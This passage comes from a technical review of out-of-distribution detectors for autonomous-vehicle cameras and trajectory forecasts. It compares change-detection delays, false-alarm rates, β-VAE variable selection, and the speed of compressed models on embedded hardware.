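The window delays detection longer when images arrive slowly. Ramakrishna and colleagues also tested the method on nuImages, a set of real street images taken twice a second, with a window of 30 images. The detector flagged 65 of 70 out-of-distribution images and missed the first five, which they attribute to the window. At two images a second, five images take 2.5 seconds, compared with a quarter of a second at 20 images a second.

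### Delay and false alarms in the braking tests

Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 runs towards a stopped car, 108 in ordinary rain and 92 in which the rain exceeded the training limit. One of their two detectors uses Deep SVDD scores and compares the log of the martingale directly with a threshold, without a cumulative sum. At the settings below, it detected all 92 changes. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows the largest p-value that would set off the alarm if all the p-values were equal.

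| Window | Threshold | Ordinary runs with a false alarm | Average delay | p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 images | 8 | 2 | 15.1 frames | 0.013 |
| 5 images | 9 | 1 | 20.9 frames | 0.010 |
| 10 images | 12 | 1 | 14.4 frames | 0.026 |
| 10 images | 14 | 0 | 17.8 frames | 0.020 |
| 20 images | 16 | 1 | 12.0 frames | 0.051 |
| 20 images | 17 | 0 | 13.3 frames | 0.047 |

At each window length, the higher threshold removes one false alarm but delays the warning. With the five-image window, the delay is nearly six frames, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 8 m. With the 20-image window, it is just over one frame.

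The longest window gives the earliest alarms because the rain grew gradually, and the images became mildly unusual well before they became very unusual. A window of 20 can reach its threshold with p-values around 0.05, but a window of five needs strong evidence from every image (last column). After a sudden extreme change, a short window could well be faster.

The delays also depend on how the experimenters defined the change. There was hardly anything to detect for much of the delay, because the rain setting rose by only 0.1 to 0.5 per frame and was just 1 to 7 points above the limit of 20 after 13 frames.

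Two settings produced no false alarms, but the test was too short to show that their false alarm rate is low. Each run lasted about seven seconds, so 108 runs add up to less than 13 minutes of ordinary driving. With no false alarms in that time, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14 an hour.

The guarantee also appears to have failed. If the p-values had been independent and evenly spread, the log of the martingale would have exceeded 16 in at most one window in 8.9 million. Yet there was a false alarm at that threshold in the ordinary runs, which contained only about 15,000 windows. The likely reason is that successive images resemble each other, so a threshold taken from the theory would be too low.

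Their other detector uses a variational autoencoder to reconstruct the current image N times with small random variations. This gives N p-values from one image, so the detector does not need a window over time, and a cumulative sum then tracks the evidence. It was no faster at raising an alarm (17.6 to 19.8 frames) and took far longer to compute, typically 19 milliseconds per image with N = 5 and 75 milliseconds with N = 20, against 2.2 milliseconds for the Deep SVDD detector. The 75 milliseconds is longer than the 50 milliseconds available in the braking system, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe all these times as much smaller than the interval between images.

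The 2022 article also reports tests on real video from a Ford research car. The detectors were trained on a drive on a cloudy freeway and then tested on whether they flagged a sunny residential area as different. In 50 ordinary and 50 changed sequences, the Deep SVDD detector raised no false alarms at any reported setting. Its average delay was 10 to 13 frames, or 1.4 to 1.9 seconds at the camera's seven frames a second. Weather, road type and surroundings all changed at once, so this was an easier test than slowly increasing rain.

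### The shortest possible delay

A mathematical result sets a limit on how quickly any alarm rule can react. Let γ be the average number of frames between false alarms. Let f₀ be the distribution of scores in ordinary scenes and f₁ the distribution after the change. If successive scores are independent and false alarms are rare, the best possible delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / D, where D = ∫ f₁(x) ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) dx

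D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, measures how much evidence one frame provides on average that the change has occurred. A score that is five times as common in fog as in clear weather counts as ln 5, or about 1.6, in favour of fog, and D is the mean of these values over foggy images. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to text from language models, explains that the limit arises because the detector must collect ln γ units of evidence and each observation supplies D on average.

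Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no rule can beat this limit as γ grows, and that Page's cumulative sum approaches it, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work. Lorden measured the worst-case delay over every possible time of the change and every possible history before it. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the cumulative sum is exactly optimal by this measure, not only as γ grows. Both results assume that the designer knows f₀ and f₁ and adds ln(f₁/f₀) to the sum for each score.

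The table applies the formula to normally distributed scores, at 20 images a second and one false alarm an hour (γ = 72,000). D is half the square of the rise in the average score after the change, measured in standard deviations. The fourth column gives the average delay of a single-image threshold with the same false alarm rate.

| Rise in score | AUROC | D | Single-image threshold | Cumulative sum |
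|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.76 | 0.5 | 70 s | 1.1 s |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.92 | 2 | 3.5 s | 0.3 s |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.998 | 8 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

Accumulating evidence over several images helps most when the score is mediocre. If the score separates the two kinds of image almost perfectly, a threshold on single images does nearly as well.

Because delay depends on the logarithm of γ, a cumulative sum can make false alarms much rarer with a modest increase in delay. Going from one false alarm an hour to one in 100 hours lengthens the delay by 41%, from 1.1 to 1.6 seconds in the first row. With the single-image threshold, the same change raises the delay from 70 seconds to 48 minutes.

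The formula also shows when a slower detector is worth its computing time. Doubling the rise in score from one to two standard deviations quadruples D and cuts the number of frames needed from 22 to 6. Suppose a detector with the smaller rise takes 5 milliseconds per image and one with the larger rise takes 45. Both keep up with the camera, and the slower detector raises its alarm after about 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.1 for the faster one. Even if the slower detector took 150 milliseconds and could examine only every third image, its alarm would come after about 0.9 seconds. But the extra computation is wasted if it does not increase D for the kinds of change that matter.

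Real delays will be longer than those in the table because successive images are not independent. If five frames provide as much evidence as one independent frame, the delay in the first row grows from 1.1 to nearly 5 seconds. For the same reason, doubling the camera's frame rate does not halve the delay. The designer also rarely knows f₁, since nobody can list the scores that every unfamiliar scene will produce. The designer uses the offset ω instead, and choosing it poorly loses part of the advantage.

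### When one image has to be enough

Accumulation only works if there is time to collect several images. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, note that a threshold on single observations gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs, for a given false alarm rate.

The Duckiebot, which stopped after a single unusual image, was close to that situation. Yuhas and colleagues placed an obstacle 70 cm in front of it, and the detector examined only 2 to 11 images per run. Waiting for a second unusual image would typically have added half a second.

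The robot stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs (87.5%). Its median distance from the obstacle was 14.5 cm, and in 20 runs it stopped with less than 20 cm to spare. Before each of the five collisions, the detector's last two computations had taken longer than usual, between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds each.

Yuhas and colleagues then used the recorded scores to calculate where the robot would have stopped with other thresholds. A lower threshold stopped it farther from the obstacle and reduced the projected number of collisions, but it also produced more false positives, stops made while the obstacle was still too far away to be a danger. A higher threshold had the opposite effects and left less time for a slow computation to finish before a collision.

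The threshold they used was already strict. It was the 80th percentile of the scores for ordinary images, so about one ordinary image in five would exceed it. On an empty track, at half a second per image, the robot would probably have stopped every few seconds, and the same setting would be unusable in a car. Every run had an obstacle at the end, so the 87.5% doesn't measure how often the robot would stop needlessly.

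### Monitoring forecasts of other road users

Recent work on quickest change detection, the branch of statistics that Lorden's result belongs to, deals directly with the resemblance between successive observations. It concerns trajectory prediction, in which a network forecasts where nearby vehicles will go. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applies a cumulative sum to the errors in these forecasts. Because the monitor uses the network's actual errors, it avoids the weak link between unfamiliar images and wrong outputs. But the vehicle can measure each error only after the forecast period has passed, and this wait adds to the detection delay.

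In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) found that errors in ordinary traffic switch between a low and a high level. The probability of switching at each step was 0.15 to 0.32 on highways and close to 0.9 in dense city traffic. A monitor that treats errors as independent can mistake an ordinary spell of high errors for a real change.

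Their detector therefore uses pairs of successive errors, which show both how large the errors are and how they follow one another. It collects errors in blocks of 50 and measures how far each block's distribution of pairs is from the distribution in ordinary driving. This distance, called maximum mean discrepancy, is zero when the two distributions are identical. The detector subtracts 0.05, the average distance for ordinary blocks, from each distance and keeps a cumulative sum of the results. The designer does not need to know what the errors will look like after a change.

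Guo and Su state two guarantees for a block length m and an alarm threshold b:

average time to a false alarm ≥ m · exp(q b)

average delay ≤ m b / (√d − √a)² + m √d / (√d − √a)

Here d is how far the changed distribution's distance exceeds the offset, a reflects the random variation within a block, and q is a constant that depends on a and the offset. The time to a false alarm grows exponentially with b, while the delay grows linearly. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of γ, as in Lorden's result, even though the errors are not independent.

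The guarantee on delay is useful only if d is larger than a. The paper's formula gives a value of at least 0.2 for a with blocks of 50, whatever the data, so the change must produce a distance above 0.25, five times the ordinary average. Longer blocks reduce a but take longer to fill.

Guo and Su tested the new detector on recorded vehicle paths from highways, mixed city traffic and dense city traffic. They shifted the paths by about half a metre on average, which raised the prediction error by 148%. At comparable false alarm rates, the new detector's delay was 15 to 35% shorter than that of earlier sequential methods. The table compares it with the best of these, a cumulative sum that distinguishes the two error levels, and with the better of two methods that score each moment separately.

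| Method | AUROC, highway | AUROC, dense city | False alarm rate at 95% sensitivity, highway | Same, dense city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-moment score | 0.74 | 0.62 | 57% | 73% |
| Best earlier cumulative sum | 0.88 | 0.77 | 36% | 51% |
| Guo and Su | 0.93 | 0.84 | 24% | 39% |

In another test, the new detector's delay was 17.5 steps, against 26.9 for the best earlier cumulative sum. When the errors contained more extreme values than the methods assumed, its delay grew by 17 to 18%, while that of a classical cumulative sum grew by 38 to 52%. The new detector had no advantage over a cumulative sum designed for the right size of change (16.7 steps against 16.4), so a designer who knows the smallest change that matters may not need the more complex method.

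Two details make these delays hard to apply to a vehicle. A detector that decides only at the end of each 50-step block would wait about 25 steps on average for the first block to end. The delay of 17.5 steps therefore suggests that the tested version updated continuously, but the guarantees cover separate blocks. Guo and Su also give the average time to a false alarm in that test as about 2, without a unit. If this is a base-10 logarithm, the detector raised a false alarm about every 100 steps on average, which is far too often for a car.

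### Choosing the settings from recorded drives

No formula gives reliable thresholds for video, so the designer has to find them by experiment. This takes little computing, because the detector scores each image of the recorded drives only once, and a program then tests hundreds of combinations of M, ω and τ on the stored scores.

The first replay uses ordinary drives and counts separate interruptions per hour. The designer discards every combination of threshold and time window that exceeds the vehicle's limit. The second replay uses scenes with a change and measures, for each kind of change, the delay within which 99% of the alarms arrive. The best remaining combination has the shortest such delay for the kind of change that leaves the vehicle the least time to spare. The designer should then test that combination again on new drives.

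The replay should also include the end of each change. If heavy rain has raised S to 400, ordinary images lower it by only about 15 per frame with ω = 14, so the alarm continues for more than 20 frames after ordinary images return. Cai and Koutsoukos avoid this by resetting the total to zero after each alarm, but the total must then build up again if the rain continues. Another option is to cap S slightly above τ.

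A vehicle can use two thresholds on the same total, so that it slows down on weak evidence before it stops. With ω = 14 and a steady input of 20, it could slow down when S passes 50, at frame 9, and begin to stop when S passes 100, at frame 17.

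## A full comparison in simulation: nine designs measured on quality, sensitivity and time

Published detection scores and computing times often come from different tests and different computers. Ramakrishna and colleagues measured F1, minimum sensitivity and execution time for nine designs of their β-VAE detector in the same CARLA scenes. The best design was also the fastest, and the three slowest had clearly worse detection quality. The researchers then compared the best design with Deep SVDD and reconstruction detectors.

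### What β does in training

A β-VAE is a variational autoencoder with one extra setting, β. Training adjusts the network's weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here x is the image, z is the set of latent variables, q(z|x) is the distribution the encoder gives them for that image, and p(z) is a standard bell curve for each variable. The first term is larger when the decoder rebuilds the image well from z. The second term penalizes the encoder for moving q(z|x) away from p(z), which it must do to pass on any information about the image. Setting β = 1 gives an ordinary variational autoencoder, and a higher β makes the penalty heavier.

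*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) splits this penalty into three parts: how much information the latent variables hold about the image, how strongly the variables depend on each other statistically, and how far each variable's overall distribution is from the bell curve. Reducing the dependence is useful because one variable may then respond mainly to rain and another mainly to brightness, which researchers call disentanglement. But reducing the information may stop the variables from responding to rain at all.

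Because β multiplies all three parts, raising it makes the latent variables less dependent on each other but also removes information from them. Ramakrishna and colleagues saw both effects in a network with 30 latent variables. At β = 1 the variables formed a single overlapping cluster. At somewhat higher values a few informative variables separated from the rest, and at 1.9 the variables held too little information to be useful. Chen and colleagues' variant, β-TCVAE, puts the extra weight only on the dependence between variables. On simple images of shapes and faces, it gave better disentanglement than a β-VAE, especially at high β, so it is worth trying as a replacement.

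### Choosing β and the number of latent variables

Ramakrishna and colleagues chose β and the number of variables with the mutual information gap, a measure of disentanglement that Chen and colleagues had introduced. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For each known feature of the scene, such as rain, the calculation finds the two latent variables that hold the most information about it. It subtracts the runner-up's information I₂ from the leader's I₁, divides by the feature's entropy H (its total uncertainty), and averages over the K features:

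gap = (1/K) Σ (I₁ − I₂) / H

Suppose the images have three equally common levels of rain, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. If the most informative variable provides 0.8 bits about the rain level and the second most informative provides 0.3, the gap for rain is (0.8 − 0.3) / 1.58, or 0.32. A gap of 1 means that one variable identifies the level perfectly and no other variable contains any information about it.

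Such a clean separation is more useful for diagnosing an alarm than for detection, since a variable that responds only to rain can identify rain as the cause. A detector does not need it. Two variables that both respond to rain reduce the gap, but together they may make rain easier to detect.

The table shows three ways of searching for the settings with the largest gap. Each attempt means training a new network.

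| Search | Attempts allowed | Time | Largest gap | Settings chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (every combination) | 360 | 182 hours | 0.0017 | 30 variables, β = 1.4 |
| Random | 50 | 20 hours | 0.00032 | 40 variables, β = 1.5 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50 | 14 hours | 0.0018 | 30 variables, β = 1.4 |

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to predict which settings to try next. It reached its best settings on attempt 16 and stopped early. The grid search happened to reach the same settings on its fifth attempt, but then had to try all the others.

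A gap of 0.0018 is very small on a scale from 0 to 1. The leading variable for each feature held barely more information than the runner-up, so even the best network was far from disentangled by this measure. An earlier short paper, *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2020), reports arriving at the same settings with a gap of 0.000072, 25 times smaller. The two values are not directly comparable because the training images were different.

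Differences this small may also reflect chance in training. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that disentanglement scores depend heavily on the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other random choices in training. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), settings chosen with one seed did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and measure stayed the same, but in only 59.3% on a different dataset.

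Ramakrishna and colleagues averaged each gap over five calculations, but all five used the same trained network, so the average does not reduce the effect of the seed. A designer who uses their method should train several networks with the chosen settings and compare their sensitivities on validation scenes. The designer should also try fewer than 30 variables, because their search covered 30 to 200 and selected 30, the smallest number.

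### Selecting five of the 30 variables

Ramakrishna and colleagues next looked for the latent variables that respond to rain and brightness. For each variable, they calculated the KL divergence from the bell curve in every image, took the change from each image to the next, and averaged these changes over the scene. They then calculated the variance of that average across three scenes with different amounts of rain, and across three with different brightness. The table lists the four variables with the highest variance in each group.

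| Rank | Rain scenes | Brightness scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | variable 2 (0.09) | variable 25 (0.16) |
| 2 | variable 25 (0.06) | variable 0 (0.09) |
| 3 | variable 0 (0.05) | variable 20 (0.07) |
| 4 | variable 29 (0.02) | variable 2 (0.07) |

The two lists contain five different variables, and the detector uses all five. Variable 2 also serves as the indicator for rain and variable 25 as the indicator for brightness. The separation is only partial, as the small gap suggests, because variable 25 ranks second for rain and variable 2 is also on the brightness list.

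A weakness of this selection method is that it would reject a variable that recorded the rain setting perfectly. The setting was constant within each training scene, so such a variable would not change from image to image, and its average change would be zero in all three scenes. The method selects variables that fluctuate more in some conditions than in others. It worked here, perhaps because falling rain and bright light also make successive images differ more. Comparing each variable's average level between scenes would be a more direct test.

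Using fewer variables can improve detection because the detector's score is the average of their KL divergences, and variables that do not respond to a change in the scene add only noise to that average. Suppose the divergences of 30 variables vary independently in ordinary scenes, each with a standard deviation of 1, and rain raises five of them by 1. The average of those five rises by 2.2 of its own standard deviations, but the average of all 30 rises by only 0.9. With all 30, the detector would need six times as many images to raise an alarm, according to the formula for the shortest possible delay.

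### Results for the nine designs

Ramakrishna and colleagues calculated F1 from the nominal, combined and new-road scenes described earlier, and minimum sensitivity from the two scenes with a single change. They averaged execution time over all five scenes.

In the table, "gap" and "loss" are the measures used to choose a design's settings. "Gap" is the mutual information gap. "Loss" is the training objective, which doesn't require images labeled by rain or brightness. The last three designs use every latent variable because the method for selecting latent variables needs those labels.

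| Chosen by | Search | Latent variables, β | Variables used | F1 | Minimum sensitivity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Bayesian | 30, 1.4 | 5 | 96.98% | 96% | 74.09 ms |
| Gap | Grid | 30, 1.4 | 5 | 96.98% | 96% | 74.09 ms |
| Gap | Random | 40, 1.5 | 5 | 80.75% | 35% | 79.15 ms |
| Loss | Bayesian | 30, 1.0 | 5 | 95.83% | 63% | 75.39 ms |
| Loss | Grid | 40, 1.0 | 5 | 84.65% | 54% | 78.85 ms |
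| Loss | Random | 30, 1.2 | 5 | 94.90% | 71% | 74.98 ms |
| Loss | Bayesian | 30, 1.0 | all 30 | 85.89% | 73% | 379.47 ms |
| Loss | Grid | 40, 1.0 | all 40 | 68.96% | 42% | 488.85 ms |
| Loss | Random | 30, 1.2 | all 30 | 89.73% | 53% | 396.89 ms |

Both searches produced the same settings, so the first two rows describe the same detector and there are only eight distinct designs. That detector has the highest F1, the highest minimum sensitivity and the shortest time, so a designer who had tested all eight would not have to trade speed against quality.

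The fourth row shows the risk of relying on F1. The detector's F1 is only about one point below the best, but it missed 37% of the changed images in one of the two single-change scenes. The F1 score does not reflect these misses because it was measured on other scenes, including the combined one, where responding to either change is enough.

Each single-change scene has 234 images after the change, at 13 images a second. If all the misses came at the start of this period, a sensitivity of 96% means the alarm came after about 9 images, or 0.7 seconds. A sensitivity of 63% means a delay of 87 images, or 6.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car would travel 20 m during the first delay and 185 m during the second.

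These percentages depend on the length of the scene. By the same calculation, a 9-image delay in a scene twice as long would give a sensitivity of about 98%, without any improvement in the detector. Delay also limits F1. The best design's average delay was 12.6 images, which limits F1 to about 97% even with no false alarms, assuming that the calculation pools the images of the three scenes. Its F1 of 96.98% is therefore about as high as that delay allows, and raising it further would require a shorter delay.

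The 2022 journal version by Ramakrishna and colleagues still swaps the formulas for precision and recall, which leaves some doubt about the minimum sensitivities. If they used the printed formula for recall, the column shows the share of alarms that were correct. Each scene has only 26 images before the change, so it can contain at most 26 false alarms. For only 63% of alarms to be correct, the detector could have flagged at most 44 of the 234 changed images, even if it had flagged all 26 ordinary ones. For 35%, it could have flagged at most 14 changed images. No working detector is likely to perform that badly, so the figures are probably true sensitivities.

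Three of the networks appear in the table twice, once with five variables and once with all. Using all the variables lowered F1 by 5 to 16 points. Minimum sensitivity fell in two of the networks but rose from 63% to 73% in the one with 30 variables and β = 1.0, so selecting five had probably discarded a variable that responded to the weaker change. If the best design were not available, a designer who required a minimum sensitivity of 70% would probably take the network with β = 1.2 and five variables, whose F1 is about one point lower than that of the design in the fourth row.

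The number of latent variables may have mattered as much as the method of choosing β. All three designs based on 40 variables had a lower F1 than every design based on 30. But each setting had only one trained network, so the results cannot separate this effect from that of the random seed. *A Sober Look* raises the related objection that a good score from one setting and one seed proves that a good model exists, but does not help a practitioner find one.

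### Why using all the variables took so long

The designs that use every variable took 379 to 489 milliseconds per image, so they could examine only about one image in every five to seven. Each additional variable added 11.7 to 12.9 milliseconds, based on a comparison of the two versions of each network.

The method requires far less computation than that. The encoder produces all 30 variables in a single pass, whichever ones the detector uses. Calculating the KL divergence of one variable takes a few arithmetic operations, and a processor core can do millions of those in 12 milliseconds. After averaging the divergences, the detector calculates one p-value and one martingale per image, however many variables it uses. The extra time therefore probably comes from how Ramakrishna and colleagues programmed the scoring.

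Their other measurements support this explanation. The reconstruction detector, which has to run a decoder as well as an encoder, took only 53 milliseconds, less than the 74 milliseconds of the β-VAE detector that runs an encoder alone. In their 2020 paper, a β-VAE detector took 88 milliseconds with all 30 variables and 74.09 with nine, or about 0.7 milliseconds for each additional variable. (The figure of 74.09 milliseconds appears in both papers, for nine variables in 2020 and for five in 2021, so it is unclear which detector it describes.)

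Subtracting about 12 milliseconds for each of the five variables leaves 11 to 20 milliseconds for the encoder and everything else. With efficient scoring, a detector with 30 variables might therefore take about as long as one with five. Selecting variables would still be worthwhile for its effect on F1 but would no longer save much time. When published times differ this much, a designer should count the operations each method needs before rejecting the slower one.

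### Comparison with Deep SVDD and reconstruction

Ramakrishna and colleagues also trained two Deep SVDD classifiers and two reconstruction detectors, with one of each type trained on scenes with varying rain and the other on scenes with varying brightness. They tested each detector alone and as part of a pair that raises an alarm if either member does. The table adds how far a car travels at 100 km/h during the detection delay and during the computation for one image.

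| Detector | Time | Delay | Distance, delay | Distance, computation | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, single | 41 ms | 11 frames | 23.5 m | 1.1 m | 3.2 GB |
| Deep SVDD, pair | 43 ms | 11.2 frames | 24.0 m | 1.2 m | 6.4 GB |
| Reconstruction, single | 53 ms | 13 frames | 27.8 m | 1.5 m | 3.6 GB |
| Reconstruction, pair | 57 ms | 12.9 frames | 27.6 m | 1.6 m | 7.2 GB |
| β-VAE | 74 ms | 12.6 frames | 26.9 m | 2.1 m | 2.5 GB |

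For the β-VAE detector, the 12.6-frame delay lasts 0.97 seconds and accounts for 93% of the total distance of 29 m. Making the computation instantaneous would save 2 m. Shortening the delay by one frame would save slightly more and require only a change to the alarm rule, though this may cause more false alarms.

In the earlier example of a car at 100 km/h with 100 m of sight, braking left about 29 m for detection and computing. The β-VAE detector uses all 29 m on average, so about half its alarms would come too late. Deep SVDD leaves about 4 m to spare, which is still a thin margin because nearly all alarms must come in time.

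A single Deep SVDD classifier runs faster than the β-VAE detector and detects changes slightly earlier, but it can miss an entire kind of change. When only the rain or only the brightness changed, the classifier trained on the other feature had precision and recall close to zero. Using both classifiers together corrected this and added almost no time, probably because the two networks ran in parallel on separate processor cores. On a single core, a pair could take up to 82 milliseconds, longer than the β-VAE detector takes.

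In these measurements, a Deep SVDD pair saves 31 milliseconds and 1.4 frames over the β-VAE detector but uses 3.9 GB more memory. Better programming could change both differences. If efficient scoring brought the β-VAE detector down to 20 milliseconds, it would be faster than Deep SVDD. The memory figures are also far larger than the networks should need; Feng and colleagues' encoder-only detector took up only 14 MB. The figures probably include the software libraries loaded by each program, which two networks in one program could share.

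The gap in memory would widen with more kinds of change to detect. Ramakrishna and colleagues projected that one reconstruction detector for each of the 38 labels in nuScenes, a dataset of real street scenes, would need 136.8 GB, against 10.96 GB for a single β-VAE detector with indicators for every label. Shared libraries would reduce the larger figure considerably. False alarms from a large set of detectors are harder to reduce. If each of 38 independent detectors wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images, together they would flag 32%.

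A single β-VAE can also help identify the cause of an alarm. When rain increased, the rain indicator crossed its threshold but the brightness indicator did not, and the reverse happened when brightness increased. A vehicle could use this to choose its fallback, for example switching to radar in darkness.

An alarm on the new road is correct because the road is unfamiliar, so precision here measures how well the detectors diagnosed the cause. The Deep SVDD and reconstruction detectors wrongly attributed the alarm to rain or brightness, and their precision was about 1%. The β-VAE detector with its indicators reached 46%, which is still too low for the diagnosis alone to determine the choice of fallback.

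### How far the results apply to a real car

In all the experiments, the car moved at 0.5 m/s, slower than walking pace. It covered 10 m in a 20-second scene and less than 4 cm between images. At 100 km/h it would cover 2.1 m between images, and the detector's window of 20 images would span 43 m instead of 77 cm. Buildings, signs and shadows would pass through the window much faster, which could raise or lower the false alarm rate. The conversion to metres above assumes that the delay in frames would stay the same at the higher speed, which Ramakrishna and colleagues did not test.

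The detector is barely fast enough for 13 images a second. A new image arrives every 76.9 milliseconds, and the detector takes 74.09 milliseconds on average to process one. Any image that takes 4% longer than average delays the next one. If the camera produced 20 images a second, the detector would have to skip about a third of them.

These times also come from a desktop processor. Ramakrishna and colleagues limited the number of cores to imitate a Jetson TX2, a small embedded computer. Each desktop core is still much faster than a Jetson core, so the detector would probably take longer on the real device.

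The minimum sensitivity of 96% covers only rain and brightness, the two features that guided the choice of latent variables, each in one scene on one street. It does not measure sensitivity to fog, snow or a dirty lens.

### A small test on real street images

Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues had already found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE* (2020) that the latent variables of a β-VAE respond to changes in real images from nuScenes. In the 2021 study, Ramakrishna and colleagues applied their full method to nuImages, a related dataset. They trained the network on four scenes that contained both traffic and pedestrians. The shifted scene had traffic or pedestrians but not both, and most of its images had no pedestrians.

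The detector flagged 65 of the 70 shifted images and raised no false alarms on 30 ordinary ones. At two images a second, the ordinary images cover only 15 seconds of driving, so the true rate could be as high as 720 false alarms an hour. The pedestrian indicator responded more slowly than the detector and missed the first nine shifted images.

This test shows that the method can respond to a change in real images, but the change was an unusual one to test. A street without pedestrians is rarely more dangerous than one with them, and a detector that raised an alarm on every such street would be a nuisance. The settings from the simulator also did not carry over, so Ramakrishna and colleagues had to retrain the network with β = 1.1, choose four new latent variables, and lower the offset ω from 14 to 2 and the threshold τ from 100 to 10.

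Suitable data was also hard to find. The labels in nuImages mostly describe objects such as cars and pedestrians, and its scenes do not show a feature changing gradually, which makes it difficult to identify the latent variables that respond to that feature. A manufacturer that wants to use this method on real roads would probably have to record drives for the purpose and measure rain and light with separate sensors.

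### A smaller encoder

*Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2025) shrinks this kind of encoder by distillation, training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The large encoder has five convolutional layers and 30 latent variables, one of which indicates rain and another the background (rural road, highway or city). The small encoder has the same layers with fewer neurons.

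Training brings the small encoder's latent distributions close to those of the large one, subject to two constraints. When the rain changes, the small encoder's rain variable must carry the same information about the change as the large encoder's. Its other variables must carry no more information about the change than they do in the large encoder. Without these constraints, the small network could match the large one on average while mixing up rain and background.

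The table compares the large encoder with a version that has half as many neurons. Rahiminasab and colleagues ran both on the CPU of a Jetson Nano, because in a real vehicle another network may need the GPU.

| | Large encoder | Half the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 131.83 ms | 54.33 ms |
| Model size | 12.4 MB | 4.37 MB |
| AUROC, rain | 0.97 | about 0.86 |
| AUROC, background | 0.88 | about 0.80 |

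The drop from 0.97 to 0.86 is large, although the paper describes performance as preserved. It means the chance of ranking an ordinary image above a shifted one rises from 3% to 14%. The guarantees in the paper's title limit how much worse the training losses can be on new images from the training distribution, but they don't limit missed shifts.

The small encoder would raise an alarm about as soon as the large one, according to a rough estimate from the formula for the shortest possible delay. Its lower accuracy cancels nearly all its gain in speed. The estimate assumes normally distributed, independent scores, one false alarm an hour, and an encoder that starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last. For a change in rain, the large encoder would need about 3 images (0.4 seconds) and the small one about 10 (0.5 seconds). For a change in background, the large encoder would need 1.0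 second and the small one 0.9.

The real comparison is probably less favourable to the small encoder, because images taken 54 milliseconds apart are more alike than images taken 132 milliseconds apart and so provide less new evidence. Its clearer advantage is that it uses less computing time. If both encoders processed five images a second, the large one would occupy the CPU for 66% of the time and the small one for 27%.

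## Fitting the detector to the vehicle's computer

A detector that keeps up with the camera on a desktop computer may be too slow on the computer in the vehicle. Distillation is one way to speed it up, and there are several others. All of them can harm detection, so it is best to apply them one at a time:

1. Time every stage of the detector on the vehicle's computer.
2. Shrink or simplify the images.
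3. Lower the precision of the network's numbers.
4. Prune the network (remove weights that contribute little) or distil it into a smaller one.
5. Decide which process and which chip runs each stage.
6. Measure response time and detection quality again on the vehicle's computer.

Timing each part of the detector comes first because the network is not always the slowest part. In the β-VAE detector of Ramakrishna and colleagues, for example, scoring probably took most of the time, so a smaller encoder would have saved little time.

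### Searching for a smaller input

Yuhas and colleagues compressed a β-VAE detector and an optical-flow detector for two small robot computers. One was a Jetson Nano, and the other was a Raspberry Pi 4 with a Coral Edge TPU, a plug-in chip that speeds up neural networks. Their images came from a model town with an eight-metre track and five backgrounds. Software added rain and snow to the images and changed their brightness.

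The original β-VAE detector used colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. A genetic search, which imitates breeding, was used to find a smaller input. Each design had three "genes": the image width, colour or greyscale, and the method of calculating the smaller image's pixels (interpolation). The search scored five designs, combined the genes of the better ones, changed some genes at random, and repeated these steps.

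A design's score was the harmonic mean of its AUROCs for rain and brightness. Separate searches covered small, medium and large images, so that fast designs would also be found. The table shows the highest-scoring design in each size range and its score at three levels of numerical precision.

| Input | Interpolation | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 pixels wide, grey | bilinear | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.817 |
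| 86 pixels wide, grey | nearest neighbour | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| 212 pixels wide, grey | nearest neighbour | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Original, 224 pixels wide, colour | bilinear | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.836 |

Greyscale performed best in every size range, so colour evidently added little for detecting rain and brightness. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest original pixel, performed best in two of the three. Yuhas and colleagues suggest that it keeps the edges of raindrops sharp. Real rain on a lens is blurrier than rain drawn by software, so this advantage may not hold on real roads.

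Response time reportedly fell by 37.5%, with a 3.5% loss of AUROC. That loss matches the 29-pixel design at 32-bit precision (0.802 against 0.831). Its input contains 179 times fewer numbers than the original, so most of the remaining time is probably spent on work that does not depend on image size. Its 8-bit version looks like a better choice because it lost only 1.7% of AUROC, and on the Jetson the small 8-bit detectors ran faster on the CPU than the 32-bit ones did on the GPU.

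For the optical-flow detector, the search covered image size, interpolation and the number of flow fields. The table gives the harmonic mean of the detector's AUROCs for rain and snow.

| Input | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 64 | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.904 |
| 96 × 128 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| 120 × 160 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.982 |
| Original, 120 × 160 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.979 |

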